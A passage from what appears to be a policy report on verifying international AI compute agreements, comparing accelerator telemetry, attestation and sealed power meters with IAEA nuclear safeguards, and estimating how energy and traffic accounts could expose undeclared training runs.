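To check the telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop computer's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the accelerator reported, so the sensor tracked changes in power well. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, and everything in the computer except the accelerator then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power but the accelerator's telemetry did not, so a meter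 outside the server could expose some disguises that don't show up in the accelerator's readings.

### Signed readings and attestation

All of these results assume truthful readings. If a cloud company is monitoring its customers, this may be reasonable, because customers do not normally control the computer's underlying software. At a declared facility, the operator does control it. Rahman and Tajdari say three protections would then be necessary:

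1. The monitoring software reads the counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
2. A key built into the hardware signs each set of readings. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the verifier, so old readings cannot pass as new ones.
3. The chip proves that it is running the approved monitoring software and not a substitute that reports everything as inference.

The third protection is attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and software. NVIDIA has offered it on accelerators since the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the verifier checks a report from the chip. The chip signs the report with a private key, and a chain of certificates links that key to the chip's identity and finally to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It then compares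 the report's firmware measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

A valid report is good evidence that the chip is genuine and started with approved firmware. It does not show what programs the chip ran afterwards or how many operations they performed. The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which could be a problem in an agreement between rival states.

A power reading can also carry a valid signature and still be wrong if someone has altered the card. Yang and colleagues note that some hobbyists change the resistors on their cards to get around power limits, which makes the sensor read too low. The verifier would therefore also need a tamper-evident enclosure or an independent power measurement.

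### What manufacturers already offer

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software for monitoring large groups of accelerators. News outlets reported that it could also estimate a chip's location, which might help to detect smuggling. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA confirmed that the technology could indicate which country a chip was in and said that an initial rollout to customers was beginning. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed the location feature. Country-level location could show that a chip had gone abroad, but not that it had moved from a declared data center to a secret one in the same country.

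NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A program on each server sends telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA says the service supports the H100's generation and the two after it, but offers attestation only on the two newer ones. The example facility's H100s could therefore send readings, but without attestation. NVIDIA says attestation confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration unaltered, which does not prove that every power or activity reading is correct.

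The service receives the readings outside the operator's own database. But the operator chooses whether to install the program, and it runs on the operator's server, where someone could change its input.

### Proposals for dedicated monitoring hardware

| Measure | Status | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counters read through the driver | Available | A chip's activity, if the operator has not changed the readings |
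| Attestation | Available on some accelerators | That the chip is genuine and started with approved firmware |
| Fleet monitoring | Available and optional | A large operator's inventory and chip activity, with the same reservation |
| Location check | Optional rollout reported in 2025 | The country where a chip is |
| Tamper-resistant, signed activity counters for a verifier | Proposed | That the readings came unaltered from a particular chip |
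| Workload certificates | Proposed | What work the operator declared when it loaded a program |
| Separate monitoring processor | Proposed | Activity measured by hardware outside the operator's control |

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates that would build on attestation. When loading a program, the operator would state whether it was for training or inference and where in memory the model and data would be. Trusted software on the chip could check these statements and sign a record for the verifier. An operator might still delete a certificate or use altered chips that exchange data without recording it, so the verifier would need another way to check that the set of certificates was complete.

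*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers hardware that could report the amount of computation used and the arrangement and location of a training cluster, and presents the methods as open research questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the protected processing areas in current accelerators also need more research before a regulator could rely on them.

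The most extensive proposal would put a separate processor beside the accelerator, inside a secure enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call it a guarantee processor and compare several ways to connect it, from changes in software and firmware to hardware that manufacturers would build into new accelerators. They also consider retrofits, which would be the only way to add such a processor to the example facility's 16,384 H100s without replacing them.

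## Operator reports or sealed meters

A monitoring processor beside each chip or a meter on a power cable would help only if both parties trusted it. Telemetry requires the verifier to trust the operator's software, the chip's firmware and the chip's manufacturer, while the operator risks little because it decides what to report. With a sealed meter, the verifier depends much less on the operator, but the operator has to accept a device it does not control beside expensive equipment. The example facility's accelerators cost nearly $500 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar choice for decades and use both kinds of instrument.

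### How the IAEA shares and protects instruments

Inspections start from what states declare (IAEA, 2016). To check a declaration, inspectors can bring their own instruments, share an instrument with the operator, or copy the signal from the operator's own instrument. The IAEA has to authorize shared equipment for each particular use, and a written arrangement sets out the procedures that keep the agency's conclusions independent. Authorization includes a vulnerability assessment, in which the agency or outside experts review the equipment's security.

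Inspectors also need authentication, which is assurance that a reading is genuine and came from a particular instrument. A digital instrument can provide it by attaching a cryptographic signature to each reading. Encryption is a separate protection that stops outsiders from reading the data.

A seal joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can get in without opening the seal or breaking the container. Passive seals have no electronics. Inspectors identify each one by its unique number and pattern of marks, and use it only once. Active seals monitor a loop, often an optical fiber, and log every opening and closing. Some can also report remotely. Both types provide evidence of an intrusion but don't prevent one, and inspectors have to examine the container and the loop as well as the seal.

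Unattended monitors measure continuously with no inspector present. They can also send data on their own condition, which lets the agency notice a failing part or attempted tampering early enough to respond. Those that transmit their readings keep a backup copy inside. If someone compromises a security-critical component, the agency can no longer base independent conclusions on the instrument's readings. A broken seal does not prove that anyone has removed material, so inspectors measure the material again to find out.

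### Weighing cylinders with the operator's scales

Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Steel cylinders bring in natural uranium, called feed, and carry out enriched product and depleted tails. The uranium in them is in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns into gas when heated. Modern plants weigh each cylinder while filling or emptying it, typically with four electronic weight sensors called load cells.

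Garner and Whitaker, in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*, studied how the IAEA could use these weights. The operator owns the load cells, the unit that converts their signals into a weight, and the controller that collects the readings. The IAEA would receive a copy of the controller's data and take the first reading above zero as the cylinder's starting weight and the last as its final weight. The difference would be the uranium transferred.

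Frequent readings could reveal sensitive details of how the plant operates. Less frequent readings protect this information, but inspectors may miss a cylinder's true starting or final weight. With one reading a day, for example, the first reading of a tails cylinder may come after the plant has been filling it for hours. Garner and Whitaker simulated a year at a plant that handles about 2,150 cylinders. The table shows how much uranium-235 would appear to be missing or in excess, even though the operator is honest.

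| Time between readings | Apparent discrepancy in a year | In significant quantities of 75 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3,563 kg | 48 |
| 12 hours | 562 kg | 7.5 |
| 6 hours | 185 kg | 2.5 |
| 4 hours | 83 kg | 1.1 |
| 3 hours | 37 kg | 0.5 |
| 2 hours | 8 kg | 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |

Garner and Whitaker therefore recommend readings at least every three hours. If the readings captured the right moments, the load cells would add an uncertainty of only about 2.3 kg over the year. A 7 kg hose also adds a large error if workers have attached it during only one of the two weighings. The controller could reduce this error by taking an extra reading whenever the station door opens or closes, without making the other readings more frequent.

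Missing data have much the same effect as a longer interval. If the controller fails while workers load a cylinder, inspectors lose its starting weight. They can reweigh a full product cylinder that is still at the plant, but once the plant has emptied a feed cylinder, nobody can measure its full weight again.

False data are harder to deal with, because authenticating a copy doesn't correct a weight that was already false. *Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants* lists where the IAEA takes custody of the data as one of the issues to resolve. The closer that point is to the sensor, the less operator equipment the inspectors have to trust. At the Springfields nuclear site in Britain, engineers have tested a device that makes an authenticated copy of the operator's signal near the sensor without disturbing the operator's system.

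Inspectors can also bring their own scales. *Load-cell-based weighing system for weighing 9.1- and 12.7-tonne UF6 cylinders* describes a portable system with a capacity of 18 tonnes, which American engineers built for independent checks by the IAEA. Inspectors using this system don't have to trust the operator's load cells, but it covers only the cylinders they are there to weigh.

### A sealed monitor on the gas pipe

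The IAEA owns the online enrichment monitor, which it first installed in January 2016 at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to the US Department of Energy, the technology was originally meant for an agreement under which Russia diluted highly enriched uranium. At Natanz, the IAEA used the monitor to check that Iran kept to the 3.67% enrichment limit in the 2015 nuclear deal.

A gamma-ray detector on the outside of the pipe measures the uranium-235 in the gas by counting gamma rays at 186 keV, an energy characteristic of that isotope (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016, *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). Pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of uranium in the pipe, and the enrichment is the ratio of uranium-235 to that total.

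The monitor needs no radioactive source. According to *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, it calibrates itself from ordinary pressure changes in the pipe. It can also sit outside the centrifuge halls, so inspectors can maintain it without entering them.

The IAEA puts every component in a sealed box and connects the boxes with special tubing. Special paint reveals attempts at tampering. A computer in a sealed cabinet calculates the enrichment, stores the results, and encrypts and transmits them. Duplicate components and batteries keep the system working through faults and power cuts. Laboratory analysis can take three weeks or longer, mostly because the samples have to travel from Iran to Austria, but it is more precise, so the agency planned to continue some sampling.

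The monitor measures enrichment, so inspectors also need weights or flow measurements to estimate how much uranium-235 has passed. It covers only the pipes it is attached to. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants* describes it as covering all the declared gas in those pipes, so it misses any gas that an operator sends by another route.

None of these protections could keep the monitor in place against the host's wishes. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to data from the equipment installed under the nuclear deal, and in June 2022 it removed the equipment. At the time, inspectors could still measure Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium, but they could not recover everything the instruments would have recorded.

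### Applying both methods to a data center

The closest nuclear precedent for a power meter is a monitor on a research reactor. The IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate the reactor's thermal power, which can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared material.

At a data center, the operator's existing meters in its backup power supplies and racks correspond to the cylinder scales. The verifier could take an authenticated copy of their readings, preferably near the sensor. A sealed meter around a power cable would correspond to the enrichment monitor.

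Missing readings are a more serious problem at a data center than at a nuclear plant, because computation leaves nothing to measure again. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to treat gaps. A cautious rule would count missing time as hidden computation. At the example facility's declared rate, a six-hour gap would count as about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, a seventh of the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

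### The life of a sealed meter

The example facility would need about 12 sealed meters to cover the outputs of its backup supplies. The verifier can buy the parts from suppliers it trusts, but the operator may then suspect hidden functions. As with network taps, a simple, published design would help, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator's side also observe manufacture and assembly. The most sensitive component is the private key, the secret number a meter uses to sign its readings, because anyone with a copy can forge readings. It is safest for each meter to generate its own key after assembly, and the verifier needs a way to cancel stolen keys.

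The next step is a random inspection. The verifier might deliver 30 identical meters, and the operator picks 10 at random to take apart. The verifier then chooses 12 of the remaining 20 at random to install, and both parties seal the other eight in storage as spares. If the verifier had hidden a transmitter in three of the 30, the operator would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of those three. If only one had a transmitter, the chance would be one in three.

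The operator's engineers may also fail to recognize a malicious circuit in a meter they have taken apart. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and a full check requires removing the layers one by one and scanning each with an electron microscope. Meters can use simpler chips, which are easier to check.

The operator's electricians would probably install the meters, because installation affects the facility's power supply. Inspectors would have to watch the work closely. A current transformer with a ratio of 3,000 to 5 produces 5 amps when 3,000 amps flow through the cable. If someone sets the meter for a ratio of 2,000 to 5, every reading will be a third too low, even though the meter works and its signatures are valid.

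Inspectors can find such a mistake during calibration, when they compare the meter with a portable reference instrument at several loads. This comparison proves little if the operator supplied the reference instrument. It also becomes worthless if somebody changes the wiring afterwards, so the inspectors should calibrate and seal the meter in one visit.

The seals have to protect the current transformers, the voltage connections and the wires to the meter. Otherwise someone could take a sensor off its cable without touching the meter's box. Inspectors who check passive seals once a quarter may discover a break months late. An active seal can signal an opening immediately, but someone still has to investigate.

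The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspectors who responded quickly might therefore arrive before the example facility finished a run of 10^24 operations, which would take 42 hours.

Once the meter is working, each signed reading should include the time and a serial number, so that the verifier would notice if someone deleted, repeated or reordered readings. The main danger at this stage is that someone extracts the private key, which would let them forge readings that pass every check. Baker and colleagues warn that even dedicated security chips have a poor record. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification.

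Maintenance also creates opportunities for tampering, since repairs may require opening the enclosure. Both parties should attend repairs, and the inspectors should recalibrate and reseal the meter afterwards. Software updates are another risk, because anyone who can approve one alone can change how the meter works. Requiring both parties' approval removes that risk but may delay an urgent correction. An operator could also deliberately cause minor faults so that the verifier gets used to gaps in the data.

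When the meter is retired, the verifier will want to examine it in a laboratory for signs of tampering, while the operator will not want stored readings to leave the site. They could destroy the memory on site and let the verifier take the rest, but this might also destroy evidence that someone had altered the meter's software.

### Why an operator might object

Power readings can reveal trade secrets. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, used a chip's power and temperature readings to identify the family of language or image model it was running, with an average accuracy of more than 89%. The readings also revealed details of a model's design, such as its number of layers. The researchers tested known models, most of them public and all small by current standards, so the result does not show that anyone could work out the design of an unfamiliar frontier model this way.

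NVIDIA responded that users should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive work. A verifier that relied on telemetry would need operators to do the opposite.

How much a meter reveals depends on where it is. Each of the 12 meters at the backup supplies would measure the combined power of about 1,365 accelerators and their servers, which should hide most details of a model's design. The readings could still show when a large training run starts, stops or fails, which competitors might find useful. A fast probe on a single accelerator would reveal much more. An antenna that measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions to check its clock speed might also pick up other information about the chip's workload.

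The operator also has to consider that a foreign instrument may do more than the verifier has declared. It could record faster than agreed or contain a hidden radio. Sabotage is a greater concern with devices that carry the current, such as interposers between a chip and its power supply, than with a sensor clamped around a cable, which cannot interrupt the current. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the devices off the internet so that they cannot easily send data to the verifier and the verifier cannot easily send a command to many of them at once.

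### Limiting what the verifier learns

The simplest protection is to report less often. In the cylinder study, this reduced accuracy because each reading recorded the weight at a single moment. An electricity meter adds up energy continuously, so 15-minute reports give the same monthly total as reports every second. However, the verifier could no longer look for the regular rises and falls in power during a training run.

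A sealed computer on site could analyze the fast readings and release only the result, as the one at Natanz does for enrichment. For larger calculations, Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the operator controls the room around them and checks what leaves it. A metal enclosure can block radio signals, and guards can make sure nobody carries out a storage drive. Inspectors who need to read a meter's logs can do so on site under supervision, as IAEA inspectors do.

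The result could be just a yes or no on whether the readings fit the declaration. One answer a day is 365 bits a year, far too little to describe a model. The operator would still want to approve the analysis program in advance, because a verifier who could change the question every day might learn something valuable from the answers. The agreement would also need a procedure for releasing more detail after an alarm. Otherwise an honest operator could not show that a faulty sensor had caused the alarm.

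Joint inspection of the meters has to continue after installation. Following IAEA practice, Baker and colleagues would let the operator examine a random sample for unauthorized functions. The verifier could replace each examined meter with a sealed spare, so it would not have to trust a device the operator had opened.

### Comparing coverage, cost and secrecy

The table compares five sources of power data for the example facility. Telemetry can also include activity counts, which none of the meters provide.

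| Source | Devices to protect | Detail | Resistance to forgery | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | None | Every accelerator | Low, since the operator controls the software | High if the operator shares everything |
| Authenticated copies from the operator's rack meters | About 1,000 | Every rack | Moderate, since the operator still controls the sensors | Moderate |
| Sealed meters on backup supplies | About 12 | Groups of about 170 servers | High if the seals also cover the wiring | Low |
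| Sealed meters on racks | 1,024 | Every rack | High, but with many more seals to check | Moderate |
| Sealed probes on accelerators | 16,384 | Every accelerator, at high speed | Potentially high | High |

Inspectors' time could become a large part of the cost. If checking one device and its seals takes an hour, an inspector could check 12 meters in a day and a half. Checking 1,024 would take about six months of full-time work, and 16,384 about eight years. Baker and colleagues estimate that putting a sensor on every data center AI chip would require millions of devices worldwide. They suggest one per rack could be enough if the verifier accepts larger errors.

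### A few sealed meters among many operator readings

The verifier could use telemetry for detail and a few sealed meters to check the totals. At the example facility, the operator would report the power of every server and of the other equipment on each backup supply. The verifier would add up the reports for each of the 12 supplies and compare the totals with the sealed meters' readings.

A hidden training run of 10^24 operations in one month would occupy about 121 servers at the facility's declared rate. If the operator reported these servers as idle, drawing 4 kW each instead of 10 kW, the reports would be 726 kW too low, or about 60 kW for each backup supply with the run spread evenly. A sealed meter with an error of 1% would be off by only about 18 kW, so the verifier could detect the difference. If the operator spread the run over a year, it would need only about 10 servers at a time,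 and the difference would be 5 kW per supply, well within the meter's error.

An operator could make the totals match by adding the hidden servers' power to the reported figures for other servers on the same supply. To detect this, the verifier would need some sealed meters on individual racks. If the meters always stayed on the same racks, the operator could report those racks honestly and falsify the others.

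The verifier could instead put a sealed meter on every supply to every rack, keep the encrypted recordings on site, and randomly choose which ones to open after the operator has submitted its reports. If the operator had falsified the figures for 31 of the 512 racks, enough to hold the 121 servers, opening the recordings for 50 randomly chosen racks would give the verifier a 96% chance of including at least one falsified rack. The operator would reveal detailed readings for only a tenth of its racks, but the verifier would have to install and maintain all 1,024 meters.

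| What the operator does | How the readings compare | Would the mixed design reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves servers out of its reports, or reports busy servers as idle | The sealed total is higher | Yes, if the difference exceeds the error |
| Replays old telemetry | The rises and falls do not match | Usually, unless the load is very steady |
| Moves reported power from one server to another on the same supply | The totals agree | Only if rack meters cover the servers |
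| Reports the power correctly but gives a false account of the work | All the power readings agree | No |

The last row includes the energy-saving tricks in Kimpson and colleagues' experiments. Sealed meters also don't directly detect false activity counters, although some combinations of activity and power would be implausible.

A faulty sealed meter can cause disagreements too. The reading at the utility feed may help show which source is wrong. A small constant difference probably means one set of sensors reads slightly high or low, and the verifier could correct for it. But if the operator had been hiding work since the first comparison, this correction would permanently hide that work. The inspectors should therefore make the first comparison while they can see what the servers are doing, for example first with all of them idle and then with them running a known test program.

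The IAEA has a similar system that automatically compares the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment records, almost in real time. It can confirm that they agree before the operator does something irreversible, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. The equivalent at a data center would be to make the operator keep its checkpoints and detailed logs until its declarations had been matched with the meter readings, because deleting these records sooner could remove the only remaining evidence of what the chips had done.

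## Combining the readings in one account of a facility

The parties must first agree on what counts as a match between an operator's declarations and the meter readings. At the example facility, they could close an account once a month, much as a nuclear plant closes its material balance. The verifier would compare readings from several points between the grid and the finished work, and start an inquiry when two differed by more than their measurement errors allow.

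### Declarations and meters

The account starts with a list of equipment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, number and network connections of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty authority had certified its destruction. Otherwise the operator could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

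The operator would also file a drawing of every electricity supply and network link, and a list of the work it plans to run. At the end of the month it would add a log of the work it did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes something similar for cloud companies. Twice a year, they would use their allocation and billing records to calculate how much computation each customer used:

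operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

The account would list 5.3 × 10^23 operations for a customer who rented 512 accelerators for the whole month and ran them at 40% utilization. Bills are useful evidence because the customer has a copy, but the utilization figure comes from the company.

Revenue-grade meters would measure the grid feeds and on-site generators, and separate meters would measure the cooling plant. The 12 sealed meters would sit at the outputs of the backup supplies. The operator's own PDUs would measure the racks, and the verifier would take authenticated copies of their readings. Servers and accelerators would report their own power, and a gateway would record outside traffic.

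One research data center has already collected most of these power readings together. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) describes 28 days of measurements on about 70 servers in Trieste, Italy. The system read the servers every second but the facility meters and PDUs only every 30 seconds, because those instruments responded too slowly to be read reliably more often. The compressed data came to 366 GB. At the same rate per server, the example facility would produce about 11 TB a month, which is easy to store. However, the data center measured itself, so the project did not test whether the system could resist cheating.

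### Four differences

The verifier would calculate four differences:

unmetered load = feeds and generators − cooling and losses − sum of PDU readings

unreported server power = sum of PDU readings − power that the equipment reports

unexplained energy = metered IT energy − predicted energy of the declared work

unexplained traffic = recorded traffic − declared traffic

The first formula leaves out the batteries' charge because it hardly matters over a month. A large unmetered load points to equipment connected ahead of the PDU meters. Unreported server power points to undeclared servers behind those meters or to false telemetry. The other two differences test the operator's description of its work.

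The first two differences are between separate measurements of the same electricity. Nuclear plants make a similar comparison when a shipper and a receiver both measure the same material, and the IAEA's accounting handbook treats such differences separately from material unaccounted for. Unlike unexplained energy, the first two differences don't depend on a model of the work.

Unreported server power is hard to measure accurately. Pasianotto and colleagues cite comparisons in which servers' built-in power readings differed from external meters by about 5%. If every server's reading at the example facility were off by 5% in the same direction, the total would be off by 1 MW. Accelerator readings alone would not be enough, because they omit the rest of the server. In the Trieste data, the full energy use of language-model inference, including the other server parts and the building's overhead,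 was 2.4 to 4.6 times what the accelerator readings showed.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose the feed reading has an error of 0.2%, or 53 kW, and the estimate of cooling and losses has an error of 1% of the IT load, or 220 kW. If the two are independent, the unmetered load has a standard deviation of:

√(53² + 220²) = 226 kW

If these errors were random and changed with every 15-minute reading, the average over the month's 2,880 readings would be off by only 4 kW. A single undeclared server drawing 10 kW would then stand out.

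Calibration errors, like those of a nuclear plant's scales, do not average out. A 1% error shared by all the site's PDUs would put their total off by 220 kW and raise the combined standard deviation from 226 to 316 kW.

A dishonest operator can also exploit shared errors. If it knows that its PDUs read 1% high, it can connect about 160 undeclared accelerators upstream of them and the total will still balance.

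A fixed error cancels out when the verifier compares one week with another. If the unmetered load has stayed near 0.1 MW for months and then jumps to 0.8 MW overnight, a calibration error is an unlikely cause. The comparison works only if inspectors have searched the building before the first one is made. The estimate of cooling and losses may drift with the weather, which makes a slow increase harder to interpret than a sudden one.

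### An undeclared row of accelerators

Suppose the operator adds a row of 512 undeclared accelerators and connects it ahead of the backup supplies. The row fills 16 racks and draws 0.69 MW, including its share of network and storage equipment. This is about 3% of the declared IT load.

| Energy over the month | Honest facility | With the undeclared row |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds and generators | 19,008 MWh | 19,602 MWh |
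| Cooling and losses | 3,168 MWh | 3,267 MWh |
| Sum of PDU readings | 15,840 MWh | 15,840 MWh |
| Unmetered load | 0 | 495 MWh |

The standard deviation of 226 kW comes to 163 MWh over the month, so the discrepancy is about three standard deviations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is 526 kW, and the verifier has a 76% chance of detecting the row. The row would need about 610 accelerators for the chance of detection to reach 90%.

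These odds depend on the assumed errors. An error of 0.2% at the feed is realistic only if technicians have calibrated the meter together with its transformers. With the 0.47% calculated earlier for uncorrected equipment, the chance of detection falls to 65%. If the feed error stays at 0.2% but the PDUs also share a 1% error, the chance falls to 44%.

The sealed meters make the row much easier to find if it is connected between a backup supply and the racks. Each supply normally carries about 1.8 MW. If its meter and the PDUs below it each have an error of 1%, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 26 kW. The row would add 0.69 MW, more than 25 times that amount. To hide the row, the operator would therefore do better to connect it ahead of the backup supplies. The row would have no battery protection there, but a training run can resume from a checkpoint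 after a power cut.

At the facility's declared rate, the row would take 56 days to reach 10^24 operations, the point at which the draft treaty bans a training run. A monthly account could reveal such a run about halfway through. Even if the row trained nothing, it would break the treaty because its 512 accelerators are missing from the register.

### Undeclared work on declared chips

Suppose the operator adds no equipment and uses 121 of its declared servers for hidden training. In a month they would also perform 10^24 operations. Readings from the feed, the PDUs and the telemetry would all agree, because every watt goes to a declared server through a metered cable. Unexplained energy might also stay within its limits, because the energy per operation can vary widely. How the run could be exposed depends on what the operator says the servers were doing.

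| The operator's claim about the 121 servers | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| They were idle | Rack meters show about 10 kW per server instead of 4 kW |
| They answered customers' requests | Too little outgoing traffic, or recorded answers that a re-run does not reproduce |
| They did declared work, but slowly | No power total; possibly re-runs, activity counters, taps between servers or the rhythm of training |

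The claim about customers is fairly easy to check. At 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator and 200 bytes per token, these servers would have sent out 3.1 Gb/s, about 6% of the facility's traffic. A byte counter can show whether that traffic is missing. If the operator sends meaningless data instead, the verifier can challenge a random sample of the gateway's records.

Claiming that work ran slowly is a much better excuse. The operator would declare that its chips ran at 40% of their peak rate when they reached 42.4%, and that gap is too small to look suspicious in the balance of chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the physical signature of the work, such as its pattern of power use, because an unexpectedly efficient program might have an unfamiliar signature. However, an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, and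 Baker and colleagues list this as a problem for further study.

The sealed meters could help here if they take at least two readings a second. All 121 servers would fit behind one backup supply, and their rhythm would be much more prominent there, where they would make up 71% of the servers, than at the feed, where they make up 6%. The operator could spread the run evenly over all 12 supplies, but the run's servers would then have to exchange corrections across the whole site, where network taps could record the traffic.

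### Missing readings

When several instruments measure the same electricity, one can often replace another that fails. If a rack's PDUs fail for six hours, the verifier can estimate the rack's power by subtracting the other racks' power from the sealed meter's reading for that supply. If the verifier corrects this estimate by the difference between the instruments just before the failure, their fixed errors largely cancel.

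If the sealed meter fails at the same time, the verifier has no close substitute. Under the cautious rule for gaps, six hours without readings from one backup supply would count as about 1.2 × 10^22 hidden operations. Simultaneous failures in instruments that share no equipment would also be a reason to investigate.

The verifier has to distinguish missing readings from late ones. In the Trieste system, software on each server stored readings when the central database was unreachable and sent them later. Pasianotto and colleagues looked for gaps by counting the readings that arrived in each second. The count for the PDUs was usually 195 but fell as low as 2. A low count could mean that readings were missing, or that a round of readings began in one second and ended in the next. If the readings had serial numbers, the verifier could tell which had happened.

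### Repeated tests and false alarms

A verifier who tested each of the 12 supplies every day at a false-alarm rate of 1% would run 360 tests in a month. If the errors in these tests were independent, an honest facility would set off three or four false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the month at about 1%, the verifier would have to raise the threshold from 2.3 to 4.0 standard deviations, or from about 60 kW to 104 kW per supply, which is still only the power draw of about ten servers.

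Calibration errors make this calculation misleading. An honest operator whose instruments disagree by 120 kW would fail the test every day, and each new alarm would add no information. The verifier should therefore test for changes since the initial inspection. It should also record the share of time spent in alarm as well as the number of alarms, because an alarm that never stops would count as only one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports both measures for a single chip.

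Even brief tampering can spoil a baseline. In the same single-chip study, the monitor's threshold was set from 28 minutes of declared work. When 90 seconds of training were added to that work, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training.

### After an alarm

The inspectors would first check their own instruments. They would look at the seals, compare the feed meter with a second one and make sure that no readings were missing. If the difference remained, they could follow the steps that Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings:

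1. Ask the operator for an explanation. It may have connected a new pump to the wrong circuit. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent commission of experts for such questions, as in some arms control agreements.
2. Investigate the suspicious area more closely. For an unmetered load of 0.69 MW, inspectors could trace the cables and count the racks. The IAEA sometimes measures a plant's whole inventory again for the same reason, although this is slow and expensive.
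3. Use more intrusive methods. The tests could release more detail, and more people could read the operator's declarations, starting with its own employees. Inspectors would read its code only as a later step.
4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the chips be switched off during the investigation.

A shutdown would stop any hidden run on those chips, but at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, a day without the example facility would cost nearly $800,000. An honest operator would want compensation for a false alarm, so the agreement should say who pays.

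An operator might also commit many small violations, each ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could discourage this by imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, before they have conclusive proof.

Monthly accounts would be too slow for the worst case, because the whole facility could perform 10^24 operations in 42 hours. Daily accounts would leave time to respond. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most verification methods rises roughly in proportion to how often the verifier uses them, but the automatic comparisons in this account should cost less to repeat than inspections.

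### Three larger monitoring packages

Power and network readings are only one part of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements.

| Proposal | Role of power and network readings | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Two of six layers of verification | The inquiry becomes more intrusive step by step |
| Scher and Thiergart | One way to confirm the operator's registry of chip activity | The operator has not shown that too few chip-hours remain for a violation |
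| Draft treaty, Article VII | One of six listed methods | The chips must be switched off |

Baker and colleagues want each layer to be able to verify compliance by itself, so that a failure in one does not defeat the others. One layer uses security features in the chips, one uses network taps, and one combines power meters and similar sensors with re-runs of declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. These could expose the hidden run on declared servers even if every meter reading balanced, since someone had to write and start the program. They would also be ready sooner than the technical layers, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

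Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about power readings. They think a well-resourced state could probably defeat attempts to classify work from power use alone. Temporary access to the operator's code would make classification more likely to succeed. They also argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready.

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty authority choose among inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations and re-runs. The authority could also restrict the chips' speed, number formats or connections. According to the commentary on the article, measurements from outside a data center are likely to give only some clues about its operations, and reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of methods.

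The treaty's most important difference from the other proposals is that chips must stay off if the authority can't get enough assurance that a facility is complying. The example facility might well fall under this rule if the authority relied on meters and re-runs alone, because even the most favorable energy bound would allow more than 10^24 hidden operations a month.

Meters are much better at verifying a shutdown. The energy per operation no longer matters, because the chips should not be performing any operations. One working rack would raise its PDU reading from almost nothing to about 40 kW.

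### Facilities outside the account

These comparisons apply only to buildings the verifier knows about. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that finding unknown facilities is the hardest part of enforcing an agreement. They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored facilities, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

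They consider the first two manageable because each has a last resort. The authorities can cut power to a monitored facility, and they can halt chip production at the few plants capable of it. Neither measure helps against a facility whose location is unknown. Finding such a facility also gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

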